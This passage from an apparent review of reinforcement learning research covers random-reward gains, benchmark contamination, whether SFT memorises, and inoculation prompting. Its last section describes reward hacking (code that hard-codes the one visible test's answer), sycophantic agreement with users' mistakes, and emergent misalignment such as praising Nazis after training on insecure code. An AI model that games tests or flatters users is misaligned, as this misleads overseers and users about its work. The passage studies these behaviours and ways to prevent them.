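Clipping might explain how random rewards strengthen what a model already does, but it doesn't show whether the model gets better at solving problems or at recalling answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected contamination, meaning that the test questions or their answers were in Qwen's earlier training data. Qwen's developers have not published those data, so outsiders cannot search them.

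Wu, Zhang and colleagues instead gave each model the first 60% of a question and had it complete the rest. A model that was not trained on the question should rarely reproduce the remaining text word for word. The table shows how often the models did.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
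| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |

The newer tests are an important control because some questions have predictable endings. When shown 80% of each question, even Llama completed 10% of the 2025 AIME questions exactly, although it could not have memorised them. Qwen's results on MATH-500 are far too high for predictable wording to explain. Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions from only 60% of the text, compared with 2.4% for Llama, even though the missing part often contains what the question asks for.

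This is very strong evidence that Qwen had seen much of MATH-500. In terms of the three premises, contamination is present in Qwen and weaker in Llama. The remaining step is to show that the gain from random rewards shrinks when only contamination is removed.

### Freshly generated arithmetic

The ideal test would compare two copies of a model, one trained with MATH-500 in its data and one without. Wu, Zhang and colleagues could not retrain Qwen, so they changed the test. Their program generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems, tested it on 300 others, and then did the same with ten-step problems.

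Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results on both sets, eventually beyond the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought small gains at most, which faded as the problems got longer. Performance collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards so that better answers received lower ones. They concluded that contamination, not Qwen's strength in mathematics, explains the gains on MATH-500.

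The results agree with contamination, but the experiment changed several things besides the model's familiarity with the test. One is the reward. Answers to the arithmetic problems often have many decimal places, so a model almost never gets them exactly right. Wu, Zhang and colleagues therefore gave partial credit. If the model answers $a$ and the right answer is $b$, the reward is

$$1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

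where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 99.5 instead of 100 earns about 0.75. On MATH-500 the correct reward had been 1 or 0. The graded reward carries more information, which should widen its lead over a coin flip even without any contamination.

Long arithmetic also leaves less choice of method than competition problems, where changing approach, for example by writing code, can help. If random rewards work by making a model use its best approach more often, they should help less with arithmetic, whether or not the model has seen the problems before. The experiment shows that random rewards don't help Qwen with every kind of mathematics, but not whether the gains on MATH-500 came from memory or from a change in method.

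Wu, Zhang and colleagues also rely on clipping, to explain how the model comes to produce memorised answers. They argue that a memorised solution consists of high-probability tokens, which clipping protects, while the tokens in long arithmetic have middling probabilities, which clipping mostly doesn't affect. The two groups disagree about whether clipping amplifies a useful habit or stored answers. The gain should carry over to new problems of the same kind if clipping amplifies a habit, but not if it amplifies stored answers.

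### Random rewards on a test without signs of contamination

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, looked for a gain on problems that were not in the models' training data. They propose that random rewards help when a model already has the ability a task requires, whether or not its training data included the test problems. They call this match between ability and task model–task alignment and measure it by pass@k.

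Their main evidence comes from the Operation part of KOR-Bench, a set of logic tests. Its questions define new mathematical operations for the model to apply. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B completed a single truncated question exactly, even when given 80% of the text. The researchers trained both models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They used mathematics problems for the mathematics tests and logic puzzles for the others. Each cell in the table gives the score for Qwen2.5-7B, then for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

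| Test | Before training | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 40.8% / 32.5% | 57.5% / 26.8% | 71.0% / 38.6% |
| KOR-Bench Operation | 27.2% / 60.4% | 53.6% / 69.2% | 82.4% / 76.0% |
| KOR-Bench Logic | 8.0% / 28.8% | 6.8% / 23.6% | 46.4% / 34.4% |
| BBH, a mix of reasoning tasks | 45.2% / 38.6% | 32.7% / 32.1% | 62.7% / 49.1% |

Random rewards raised Qwen's score on Operation by 26.4 points, more than on MATH-500. They also helped Llama, which had gained nothing from them in mathematics. If the completion test is reliable, random rewards can work without contamination. But the test checks only for exact wording, so it would miss similar material that a model could have seen phrased differently.

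Better formatting could also explain the gains, and the same study's reward for correct formatting alone serves as a control. That reward raised Llama's Operation score by 8.4 points, almost as much as the 8.8 points from random rewards, so Llama may have learned only to format its answers correctly. The format reward raised Qwen's score by only 10 points, so formatting is unlikely to explain its whole gain of 26.4 points.

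The evidence for model–task alignment is weaker than the evidence against contamination as the only cause. Before training, Qwen scored higher on BBH than on Operation, yet random rewards lowered its BBH score by 12.5 points. Wu, Wang and colleagues class BBH as a poor fit because they judge alignment by pass@k, which measures success over many attempts instead of one. They also class SynLogic, a test of logic puzzles, as a poor fit, but random rewards raised Qwen's score on it from 1.5% to 10.2%. To test the alignment explanation, researchers would have to use pass@k to predict the size of the gain on tasks chosen beforehand, or change a model's ability on one task and see whether the effect of random rewards changes too.

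### Whether clipping is strong enough

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) then challenged the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also calculated that, with their settings, the random push from an answer's reward was on average at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They concluded that clipping cannot provide a meaningful signal.

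The calculation is inconclusive because it compares the sizes of the two effects but ignores their directions. A random reward is as likely to push up as down, so its effect mostly cancels over many answers, while a bias that always points the same way adds up. In a simplified calculation, the total noise from $n$ answers grows with $\sqrt{n}$ and the total bias with $n$, so a bias 17 times smaller than the noise on each answer would equal it after $17^2$, or about 290, answers. One batch in these runs had 2,048. The real bias could be much smaller, since the factor of 17 is a minimum and the correction need not always point the same way. But a correction that is small for each answer can still matter over a whole run.

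Their training runs are better evidence. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved on MATH-500 when trained without clipping and sometimes got worse with it, which is the opposite of what should have happened if clipping were needed for the gain. Shao and colleagues had seen no reliable improvement without clipping, but they too had found that some of those runs improved by chance. The two groups also used different prompts and training software. Together they have shown that random-reward runs can improve without clipping, but not how often.

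Chen, Li and colleagues found that clipping consistently made the model's outputs more predictable during training, while outputs became more varied without it. Accuracy could rise in either case, so greater predictability alone cannot explain the gains.

They propose instead that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. A distilled Llama model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 training steps without clipping, though it collapsed soon afterwards. With clipping, it showed a gain similar to Qwen's, but the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. The Llama result shows that the effect is not limited to Qwen, but it is poor evidence against contamination, because the researchers acknowledge that both its base model and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500. They also limited the distilled Llama's answers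 to 8,192 tokens, so it may have gained partly by learning to finish within that limit.

The theory behind their proposal explains less than it seems to. Suppose a model writes $G$ answers to a problem and $n_c$ of them are correct. With correct rewards, the correct answers together score $n_c(1 - n_c/G)$ above the group average. If 12 of 16 are correct, that is $12 \times (1 - 12/16) = 3$. Chen, Li and colleagues define the damage from random rewards as the part of this advantage that the correct answers lose, and show that on average it equals

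$$\frac{n_c(G - n_c)}{G}$$

which is also 3 in this example. So on average random rewards destroy the whole advantage of the correct answers, for strong and weak models alike. The formula does show that the damage shrinks as a strong model approaches a perfect score, which may be why its training runs fluctuate less. But it cannot explain why any model's score should rise.

### A search for memorised answers inside the model

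If Qwen had memorised the answers, it is unclear why it got so many wrong before training. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Yan, Li and colleagues (a different team from LUFFY's developers) suggest that training with random or incorrect rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving memorised answers.

They first measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with incorrect rewards, it found the answers to MATH-500 more predictable but the text as a whole less predictable. For Llama and OLMo, the answers and the whole text both became less predictable. The Qwen result fits retrieval of memorized answers, because better general reasoning would not obviously make a model worse at predicting the questions.

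The researchers then looked for the part of the network responsible. They picked out questions that Qwen had answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards, and treated these as leaked. Then they put the original weights back into parts of the trained model. Restoring the weights in layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy on the leaked MATH-500 questions from 98% to 86%, and restoring those in layers 21 and 22 lowered it by 6 points. Accuracy hardly changed on questions that the model had answered correctly both times, or on LiveMathBench, the newer test. The researchers concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of memorised answers.

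The weak point is the definition of a leaked question. A model can go from wrong to right on a question because it retrieved a stored answer, but also because it wrote code, used the right format or had better luck. The original model already scored 78% on the leaked MATH-500 questions in this experiment, so it could already answer many of them at least some of the time. Choosing questions that the trained model got right also means that almost any change to its weights is likely to lower its score, especially on questions it only just solved.

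Results on MinervaMath add to the doubt. The team used it as a second contaminated test because Qwen's score on it changed so much during training. Restoring the original weights in layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy on its leaked questions from 88% to 72%. But in the test by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, Qwen had completed only 0.4% of MinervaMath's questions exactly. If the same layers matter for questions that the model shows little sign of having memorised, they may do something more general than retrieve stored answers.

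A further experiment avoids some of these problems. The team trained a detector to recognise leaked questions from the activity in layer 19, and weakened 50 neurons in that layer only when the detector fired. It fired on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that had changed from wrong to right, and the intervention made 19 of the 128 answers wrong again. It never fired on the 30 questions of the 2025 AIME or on 100 from LiveMathBench. Qwen's layer 19 activity therefore distinguishes many MATH-500 questions from newer ones, and part of the gain depends on the weakened neurons. But 109 of the 128 answers stayed correct, so most of the gain either does not depend on these neurons or can also arise through other parts of the network.

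### What later studies add

Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards in RLVR and calls the cause of the gains an open question. It lists three competing explanations: clipping that amplifies the model's existing habits, contamination, and the strength of the model. The studies behind these explanations used different prompts, clipping settings and models, so their results are hard to compare directly.

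The review also helps to separate noisy rewards from random ones. If a checker wrongly accepts a share $\rho^+$ of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones, theory predicts that the learning signal shrinks by the factor

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A checker that makes each kind of mistake 20% of the time leaves 60% of the signal, while a coin flip, which makes each kind 50% of the time, leaves none. The review describes an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when 40% of the training questions had reversed rewards, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. When half the questions had reversed rewards, the model learned nothing. The experiment used PPO and reversed all the rewards for a question together, but it shows that uninformative rewards don't always help, even with a Qwen model.

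Most models outside the Qwen family seem to behave as the theory predicts. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), published the same month as the review, tested random rewards on OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and SmolLM2 models. One series of runs started from checkpoints saved at different points in pretraining. At the seven checkpoints with at least 462 billion tokens of training, all 14 runs with correct rewards improved. Of the 56 runs with random rewards, 23 improved, 32 got worse and one stayed the same. After correction for the number of tests, random rewards showed no reliable effect in either direction at any of these checkpoints. A researcher who ran only one of the 23 runs that improved could easily have reported that random rewards work on these models too.

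Contamination also occurs in models other than Qwen, and it can enter at any stage of training. The developers of Olmo 3 responded to the dispute by building a separate set of problems for research on RLVR and removing overlaps with the data from earlier stages (*Olmo 3*, 2025). But *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic test, in the reinforcement learning data for another version, Olmo 3 Instruct. That model's ZebraLogic score had risen from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. The copies probably explain the rise, though nobody has repeated the training without them. Outsiders could find the copies because Olmo 3's training data are public, unlike Qwen's.

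### The controls that the dispute made standard

The final version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random or otherwise meaningless rewards as a routine control. A new reward signal should beat them on the same model, with the same problems and settings. A format reward is a useful second control because it shows how much of a gain comes from putting answers in the expected format. Both controls need several seeds, since a single run with random rewards may or may not improve performance.

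Researchers should also test a method on several model families. A gain that appears only on Qwen may be real, but it may depend on behaviours or memorised material that other models lack. Testing different sizes of one family is a poor substitute, because developers usually train them on similar data.

A model cannot have memorised the exact text of questions written after it was trained. Such questions are most informative when they resemble the older test in subject and difficulty, as the 2025 AIME resembles the 2024 one. If they differ, as the generated arithmetic does, a smaller gain could come from the change of task. The completion test can suggest that a model has seen older questions, but a model that fails to complete a question may still have seen a reworded version.

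Gupta and Joshi recommend all of these controls. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

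## Whether supervised fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises

A model that has memorised a test can score well on it and still fail on new problems. Many researchers believe that supervised fine-tuning makes a model memorise its training examples, while reinforcement learning teaches it rules that it can apply to new problems.

### The experiments behind the claim

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by changing the rules of a task after training. They first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that handles text and images, with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computing.

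One task was General Points, a card game in which the model combines four cards into an equation that equals 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the other task, V-IRL, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained with compass commands such as "north" and in the test had to use relative ones such as "left". The prompt always stated the current rule, so a model that followed its instructions could adapt. The table gives the share of games won in General Points and of correct steps in V-IRL under the changed rules.

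| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Points, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| General Points, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, though in General Points by only about 3 percentage points. The sharp drop after SFT is more striking. In another test, Chu and colleagues kept the same commands but replaced the New York routes with routes in cities around the world. Success rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 11.1% with SFT. The test has only 18 routes, so the model completed eleven more routes after reinforcement learning and one fewer after SFT.

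Chu and colleagues still found supervised fine-tuning necessary. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, every run failed because the model's rambling answers could not earn useful rewards.

### Differences other than the training method

The two methods also trained the model on different material. In SFT the model imitated expert answers, which went straight to the equation without the trial and error needed to find it. In reinforcement learning it learned from its own attempts, and a checker flagged wrong attempts so the model could try again. In General Points, reinforcement learning raised the score under the changed rule by 5.99 points with ten checking steps, but by only 0.48 with one.

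To test whether the training data caused the failure, Chu and colleagues also ran SFT on prompts that contained earlier errors and the checker's messages. The model still did badly under the changed rule, which they attributed to "the fundamental nature of SFT training". But the training prompts varied the attempts while keeping the rule the same, so the model could still ignore the sentence stating the rule. In mathematics, faulty training software also weakened some SFT baselines, which made reinforcement learning look better by comparison.

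### Fixed prompts and missing reasoning

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) varied the SFT data instead. It used General Points and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. In training, the Sokoban grid was six squares wide with one box, and the commands were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". The tests replaced these words with numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols, or made the puzzle harder.

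After SFT on bare answers, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles but none with renamed commands. Lin and colleagues then built a "fake" version, in which the prompt asked for the new commands but the program accepted only the old ones. Qwen solved 93% of these puzzles and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 90%, so the models could still play Sokoban but were ignoring the instructions about how to answer. Those instructions had never changed during training, so the models had not needed to read them. A constant feature of the prompts can also have the opposite effect, conditionalization, in which a model shows a trained behaviour only when that feature is present.

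To make the instructions matter, Lin and colleagues used four random words as the commands in each Sokoban example and defined them in the prompt. In General Points, they varied the values of the face cards. Separately, they added worked reasoning to the example answers. The table gives Qwen's success rates.

| Training | Sokoban, same rules | Commands as numbers | Larger grid, two boxes | General Points, same rules | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11 to 13 |
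|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 23% | 6% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% | 78% | 71% | 7% |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| SFT, both | 100% | 98% | 40% | 96% | 93% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% | 93% | 80% | 80% |

Varied prompts fixed the problem with renamed commands but did not help with harder puzzles, and they barely helped with the rule change that Chu and colleagues had used (last column). That test requires arithmetic with numbers above 10, which the training data never contained, so a model can read the new rule correctly and still fail. Worked reasoning raised the score from 6% to 86%, and Llama improved by about as much. The fixed prompt therefore explains SFT's failure with renamed commands better than its failure in the original card game.

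Chu and colleagues trained both methods under a single rule, so prompt variety also cannot explain the whole difference between them. Fixed prompts seem to do more harm when the examples contain only answers. With reasoning in the examples, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning in most of these tests, even without varied prompts. An exception was Sokoban with arbitrary symbols, where Qwen scored 22% after SFT with reasoning and 55% after reinforcement learning.

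The comparison with reinforcement learning is less secure than the comparisons among SFT datasets. Llama trained with reinforcement learning solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles under the training rules, so that baseline was weak. Lin and colleagues did not report reinforcement learning with varied prompts, which might have improved its results too. They also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average test score, which somewhat inflates all the results. The worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that they had trained on each task by reinforcement learning, so some of the SFT models' ability to generalise may have come from that model.

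Worked reasoning also helped in a study that used ordinary mathematics problems. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 problems with long solutions from Qwen3-32B. One pass through the data brought little improvement outside mathematics, as earlier studies had found. But after eight passes, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 44.1% to 63.3%. When trained on only the short final solutions, the model reached 48.3%. On several tests the score first fell and then recovered, so a researcher who stopped early would have concluded that SFT does not generalise. Weaker models gained little or got worse, and training on long reasoning also made models more likely to answer harmful requests.

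### The source and amount of SFT data

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, asked how much the result depends on who writes the examples and how many there are. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other benchmarks, including tests of science, planning and common sense. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. It sampled eight solutions per problem, whereas a typical SFT dataset contains one. The table shows how SFT did with one correct solution per problem, and with as many solutions in total as reinforcement learning used, including wrong ones.

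| Author of the SFT solutions | One per problem | Same number as reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, a stronger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The model trained by reinforcement learning | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

SFT caught up with reinforcement learning only when it trained on more solutions and those solutions came from a suitable source. The best mixture of solutions scored 0.6 points higher than reinforcement learning, but that gap is no larger than the standard error of the difference, and Hou and colleagues did not repeat the training with other seeds, so the result supports a tie. The model trained by reinforcement learning wrote 90% of the solutions in that mixture, so SFT did not reach this score independently of reinforcement learning.

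Part of the original gap may also come from answer formats. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, where guessing would give about 10%. This suggests that the scoring program failed to extract most of the answers. MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+ account for 6.3 points of the 8.9-point gap between this model and the one trained with reinforcement learning. On the other ten benchmarks, the SFT model averaged 41.7 and the reinforcement learning model 44.7.

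More solutions could help because they include rarer ways of solving a problem. Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods in each solution and found 138, many of them rare. When they left out solutions that used the rare methods, the trained model used such methods in 40 correct MMLU-Pro answers instead of 108. The number of different solutions also mattered more than the amount of training, since repeating a smaller set with the same compute gave worse results. But repetition can help too. Ren and colleagues found that models learned more from 2,500 long solutions seen eight times than from 20,000 seen once.

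Hou and colleagues also prove a theorem about rare methods. In their model, each question has $K$ solution methods, each with its own clue and answer. A training prompt mixes the clues, so any of the $K$ answers is correct, but a test prompt contains only one kind of clue, so only one answer is correct.

- If each method needed in the test supplies at least $1/\log K$ of the SFT answers to its question, SFT's error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^3$, as reinforcement learning's does.
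- If each supplies at most $1/K$, the SFT model is right at most half the time.

With 100 methods, these thresholds are about 22% and 1%. At most four methods can each supply 22% of the answers, so the theorem guarantees good results from SFT only when the test needs a few well-covered methods.

The proof also simplifies reinforcement learning in ways that favour it. The network has one attention layer, is trained for a single step and already maps each clue to the answer it implies. All the correct answers start out about equally likely, and training uses their exact total probability instead of sampling, so the network learns all of them equally. In a real model, some correct answers start out far less likely than others, and reinforcement learning may hardly ever sample them.

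Reinforcement learning may also generalise better because it selects better training problems. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) gives this explanation for models that handle images, and proposes filtering the supervised fine-tuning data to close the gap.

### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

A related claim is that reinforcement learning damages a model's existing skills less than SFT does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They ran dozens of hyperparameter settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old skills. Reinforcement learning left the old skills nearly intact, while SFT degraded them much more for the same gain on the new task. The SFT solutions in mathematics and chemistry came from DeepSeek-R1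 and GPT-4o, so the source of the training data differed as well as the training method.

Lai and colleagues had attributed the reduced forgetting to reinforcement learning's penalty for wrong answers, which SFT lacks. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions to separate the effect of this penalty from the effect of the source of the answers.

| Method | Who writes the answers | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting |
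|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | the model in training | yes | low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | the model in training | no | low |
| SimPO | other models | yes | high |
| SFT | other models | no | high |

Forgetting depended on where the training answers came from, not on whether the method used wrong ones. 1–0 Reinforce is especially informative because it is SFT on correct answers that the model itself generates during training.

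Shenfeld and colleagues explain the result by how far training moves the model. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and two correct answers, A and B, 30% and 10% of the time. If it learns only from its own correct answers, it eventually gives A 75% of the time and B 25%. This is the smallest change that makes it always right, with a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.4)$, or 0.92, from the starting model. If it learns to imitate a teacher that always answers B, it is also always right, but the divergence is $\log(1/0.1)$, or 2.30.

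Shenfeld and colleagues tested KL divergence against rival explanations of forgetting on a toy task, where learning to tell even digits from odd ones could make a small network forget how to recognise clothes. KL divergence on the new task, averaged over the starting model's outputs, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight changes accounted for 34 to 58%, depending on the measure, and changes in the network's internal activity for 52 to 55%. Another explanation was that reinforcement learning changes only a few weights. They traced this pattern to a number format that rounds away very small updates. With a more precise format, the pattern disappeared and performance stayed the same.

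These figures are correlations, but the toy task also allowed an intervention. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels that would move the network least and used them for SFT. The network then forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71% of forgetting, a smaller share.

Other experiments found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52, although SFT on solutions from reinforcement learning did reduce forgetting. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models had moved almost exactly the same distance by another measure, yet one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proposes an additional cause of forgetting. It proves in a simple linear model that SFT on correct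 answers can disrupt old skills because the model also learns the answers' style.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) is the most direct challenge. The researchers trained small student models to match a larger teacher's token probabilities on text written by either the student or the teacher. This let them vary who wrote the text while keeping everything else fixed. At a low learning rate, average performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times as high, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, regardless of who wrote the text. With one of the two loss functions, the models learned the new tasks equally well at both rates, so most of the forgetting was avoidable.

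The learning rate alone probably doesn't explain the gap in *RL's Razor*, because Shenfeld and colleagues tried several rates for both methods, including the low one that Piskorz and colleagues found safe. A difference in teachers may explain the disagreement. Piskorz and colleagues used a teacher from the student's own model family, so its text may have been more like the student's own than DeepSeek-R1's was like Qwen's. Their students did generalise better to harder arithmetic puzzles after training on text the students had written themselves, but this advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

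Reinforcement learning does not always prevent forgetting. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that staying close to the old model on a new task protects earlier skills only if the old and new data are similar enough.

### Which version of the claim survives

Models can follow new rules after SFT alone, and imitating correct answers causes little forgetting when the model writes those answers itself. The evidence therefore does not support the claim that SFT is inherently limited to memorising. It better supports the claim that typical SFT data are narrower than RL data and less suited to the model. These data often contain one solution per problem, written by another model, and sometimes give only the final answer under a fixed prompt.

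Reinforcement learning still has a practical advantage, because the training itself produces many solutions suited to the model. Lin et al. and Hou et al. matched its performance with supervised fine-tuning, but all or most of their fine-tuning data came from models trained by reinforcement learning. A stricter test would fine-tune on varied, worked solutions from a model that had not been trained by reinforcement learning on the task, and would give the reinforcement learning baseline equally varied prompts.

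## Why asking for bad behaviour in training can reduce it afterwards

A model that always sees the same prompt in training may learn to ignore it, as the Sokoban models did, or it may tie what it learns to that prompt. The second possibility complicates the explanation of inoculation prompting, a method that two groups published in October 2025. Developers use it when their training examples show an unwanted trait alongside a wanted one. They add a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, leave the example answers unchanged, and drop the request after training. The model then shows the unwanted trait less than a model trained without the request.

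### The original experiments

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the solutions to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on these examples, GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capitals in ordinary chat. The researchers then added "You always speak in Spanish" to the system prompt of every training example, which is the text a developer places before a conversation. When tested without that sentence, the model answered in English, though still often in capitals.

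The smaller Qwen2.5-7B behaved much the same way. After inoculation against Spanish, 75% of its answers were in capitalised English and none were in ordinary Spanish. After inoculation against capitals, 96% were in ordinary Spanish. These figures come from a test prompt that ended with "Be concise." Without those two words, the share of answers in capitalised English fell from 75% to 35%, so the result depended heavily on the wording of the test prompt.

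The method has also been tested on a more worrying problem, emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts for three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The first contained insecure code, the second reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how work is graded), and the third harmless but odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Models trained with this prompt gave far fewer misaligned answers in all three cases, though they still picked up the narrow habit in the data.

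Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in four other settings in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title. In one, they trained Qwen2-7B on Python solutions that cheat by returning the answer to the one test shown in the problem. For example, a function that should find the smallest prime divisor of any number always returned 2, because the test used the number 10. When the training prompts asked for code that passes only the given test, the trained model cheated less and solved more problems correctly. With two of the four requests, it did better than before training even though every training example cheated, probably because it also learned from those examples to follow instructions and write valid code. The other settings involved agreeing with users' wrong answers, relying on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews, and writing toxic replies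 on Reddit.

### Three explanations

The popular explanation is that training examples affect a model's behaviour through what they imply about its character. A model that learns to write insecure code for unsuspecting users may come to act like a malicious assistant in general. If the prompt asks for or permits the code, writing it doesn't imply that the model is malicious. In a control condition that seemed to support this, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class, and found no broad misalignment.

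The best-known version of this explanation is in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They propose that models learn in pretraining to associate reward hacking with misalignment, and that the prompt interrupts this association. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic team reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in reinforcement learning, and said the company had started using it to train Claude models.

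The explanation makes sense for reward hacking, but it cannot cover every case. Inoculation also works when the trained behaviour is speaking Spanish, which implies nothing about a model's character. And the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" describes the model as a bad actor rather than giving it permission to do anything. A defender could reply that the model takes on this identity only in conversations that include the prompt, but that is already close to a different explanation.

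A second account is that the request leaves the model with less to learn. SFT changes a model more when the model gives the example answers a low probability. Suppose a model would start an answer in Spanish 0.1% of the time. The loss on that choice is $-\log 0.001$, or 6.9. If a request for Spanish raises the probability to 95%, the loss is only 0.05, and training should do little to make the model more inclined to speak Spanish in general. Wichers and colleagues favour this account, and Tan and colleagues suggest it alongside the idea that the prompt "explains away" malign intent.

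The third account is conditionalization. If the model ties what it learns to some feature of the training prompts, any trained behaviour weakens when the test lacks that feature, regardless of what the training prompts said.

A formula that Wichers and colleagues sketch helps to separate the last two accounts. Let $T^*$ be how often the training answers show a trait, and $T_s$ how often the model already shows it before training when the added prompt $s$ is present. Let $k$ be the share of what the model learns under that prompt that carries over to ordinary prompts. Training then raises the trait under ordinary prompts by

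$$\Delta = k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

Suppose every training answer shows the trait and the model never showed it before training. With no added prompt, $k$ is 1 and $T_s$ is 0, so the trait rises by 100 percentage points. Now suppose only half of the learning carries over from any fixed prompt. With an irrelevant prompt, $T_s$ stays at 0 and the trait rises by 50 points. With a request that already produces the trait 80% of the time, the trait rises by 10 points. In this example, the irrelevant prompt achieves more than half of the request's reduction.

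A wanted trait that the prompt does not elicit would also rise by only 50 points instead of 100. A loss of wanted traits is therefore a sign of conditionalization, because reduced pressure to learn should affect only the trait that the prompt elicits. The popular explanation also fits the formula if $k$ is lower for bad behaviour when the prompt excuses it, so all three accounts can be partly true.

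### Evidence that the meaning of the prompt matters

Not every fixed prompt works equally well as an inoculation. Tan and colleagues tried two irrelevant ones on GPT-4.1 with the insecure code data. One was a meaningless string of characters. The other was based on a successful prompt, which said that the model's code often contains a subtle error. It kept close to that wording but left out the part about errors. Neither prevented emergent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues likewise found that irrelevant instructions, such as one not to write in C#, did much worse than requests to cheat.

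In the second paper, Wichers and colleagues tried to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers by using inoculation prompts that asked it to praise the user. The trained model praised users less, but in most cases it agreed with their mistakes as much as before or more. If conditionalization alone explained inoculation, both habits should have weakened.

If asking for a trait during training works by reducing the pressure on the model to learn it, prompts that elicit the trait more strongly before training should suppress it better afterwards. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five tests of this prediction. In the fifth, which used the base version of Qwen2-7B, none of the prompts made the model cheat before training, but some still reduced cheating afterwards. Small changes in wording could also make a large difference. For example, "Behave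 as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

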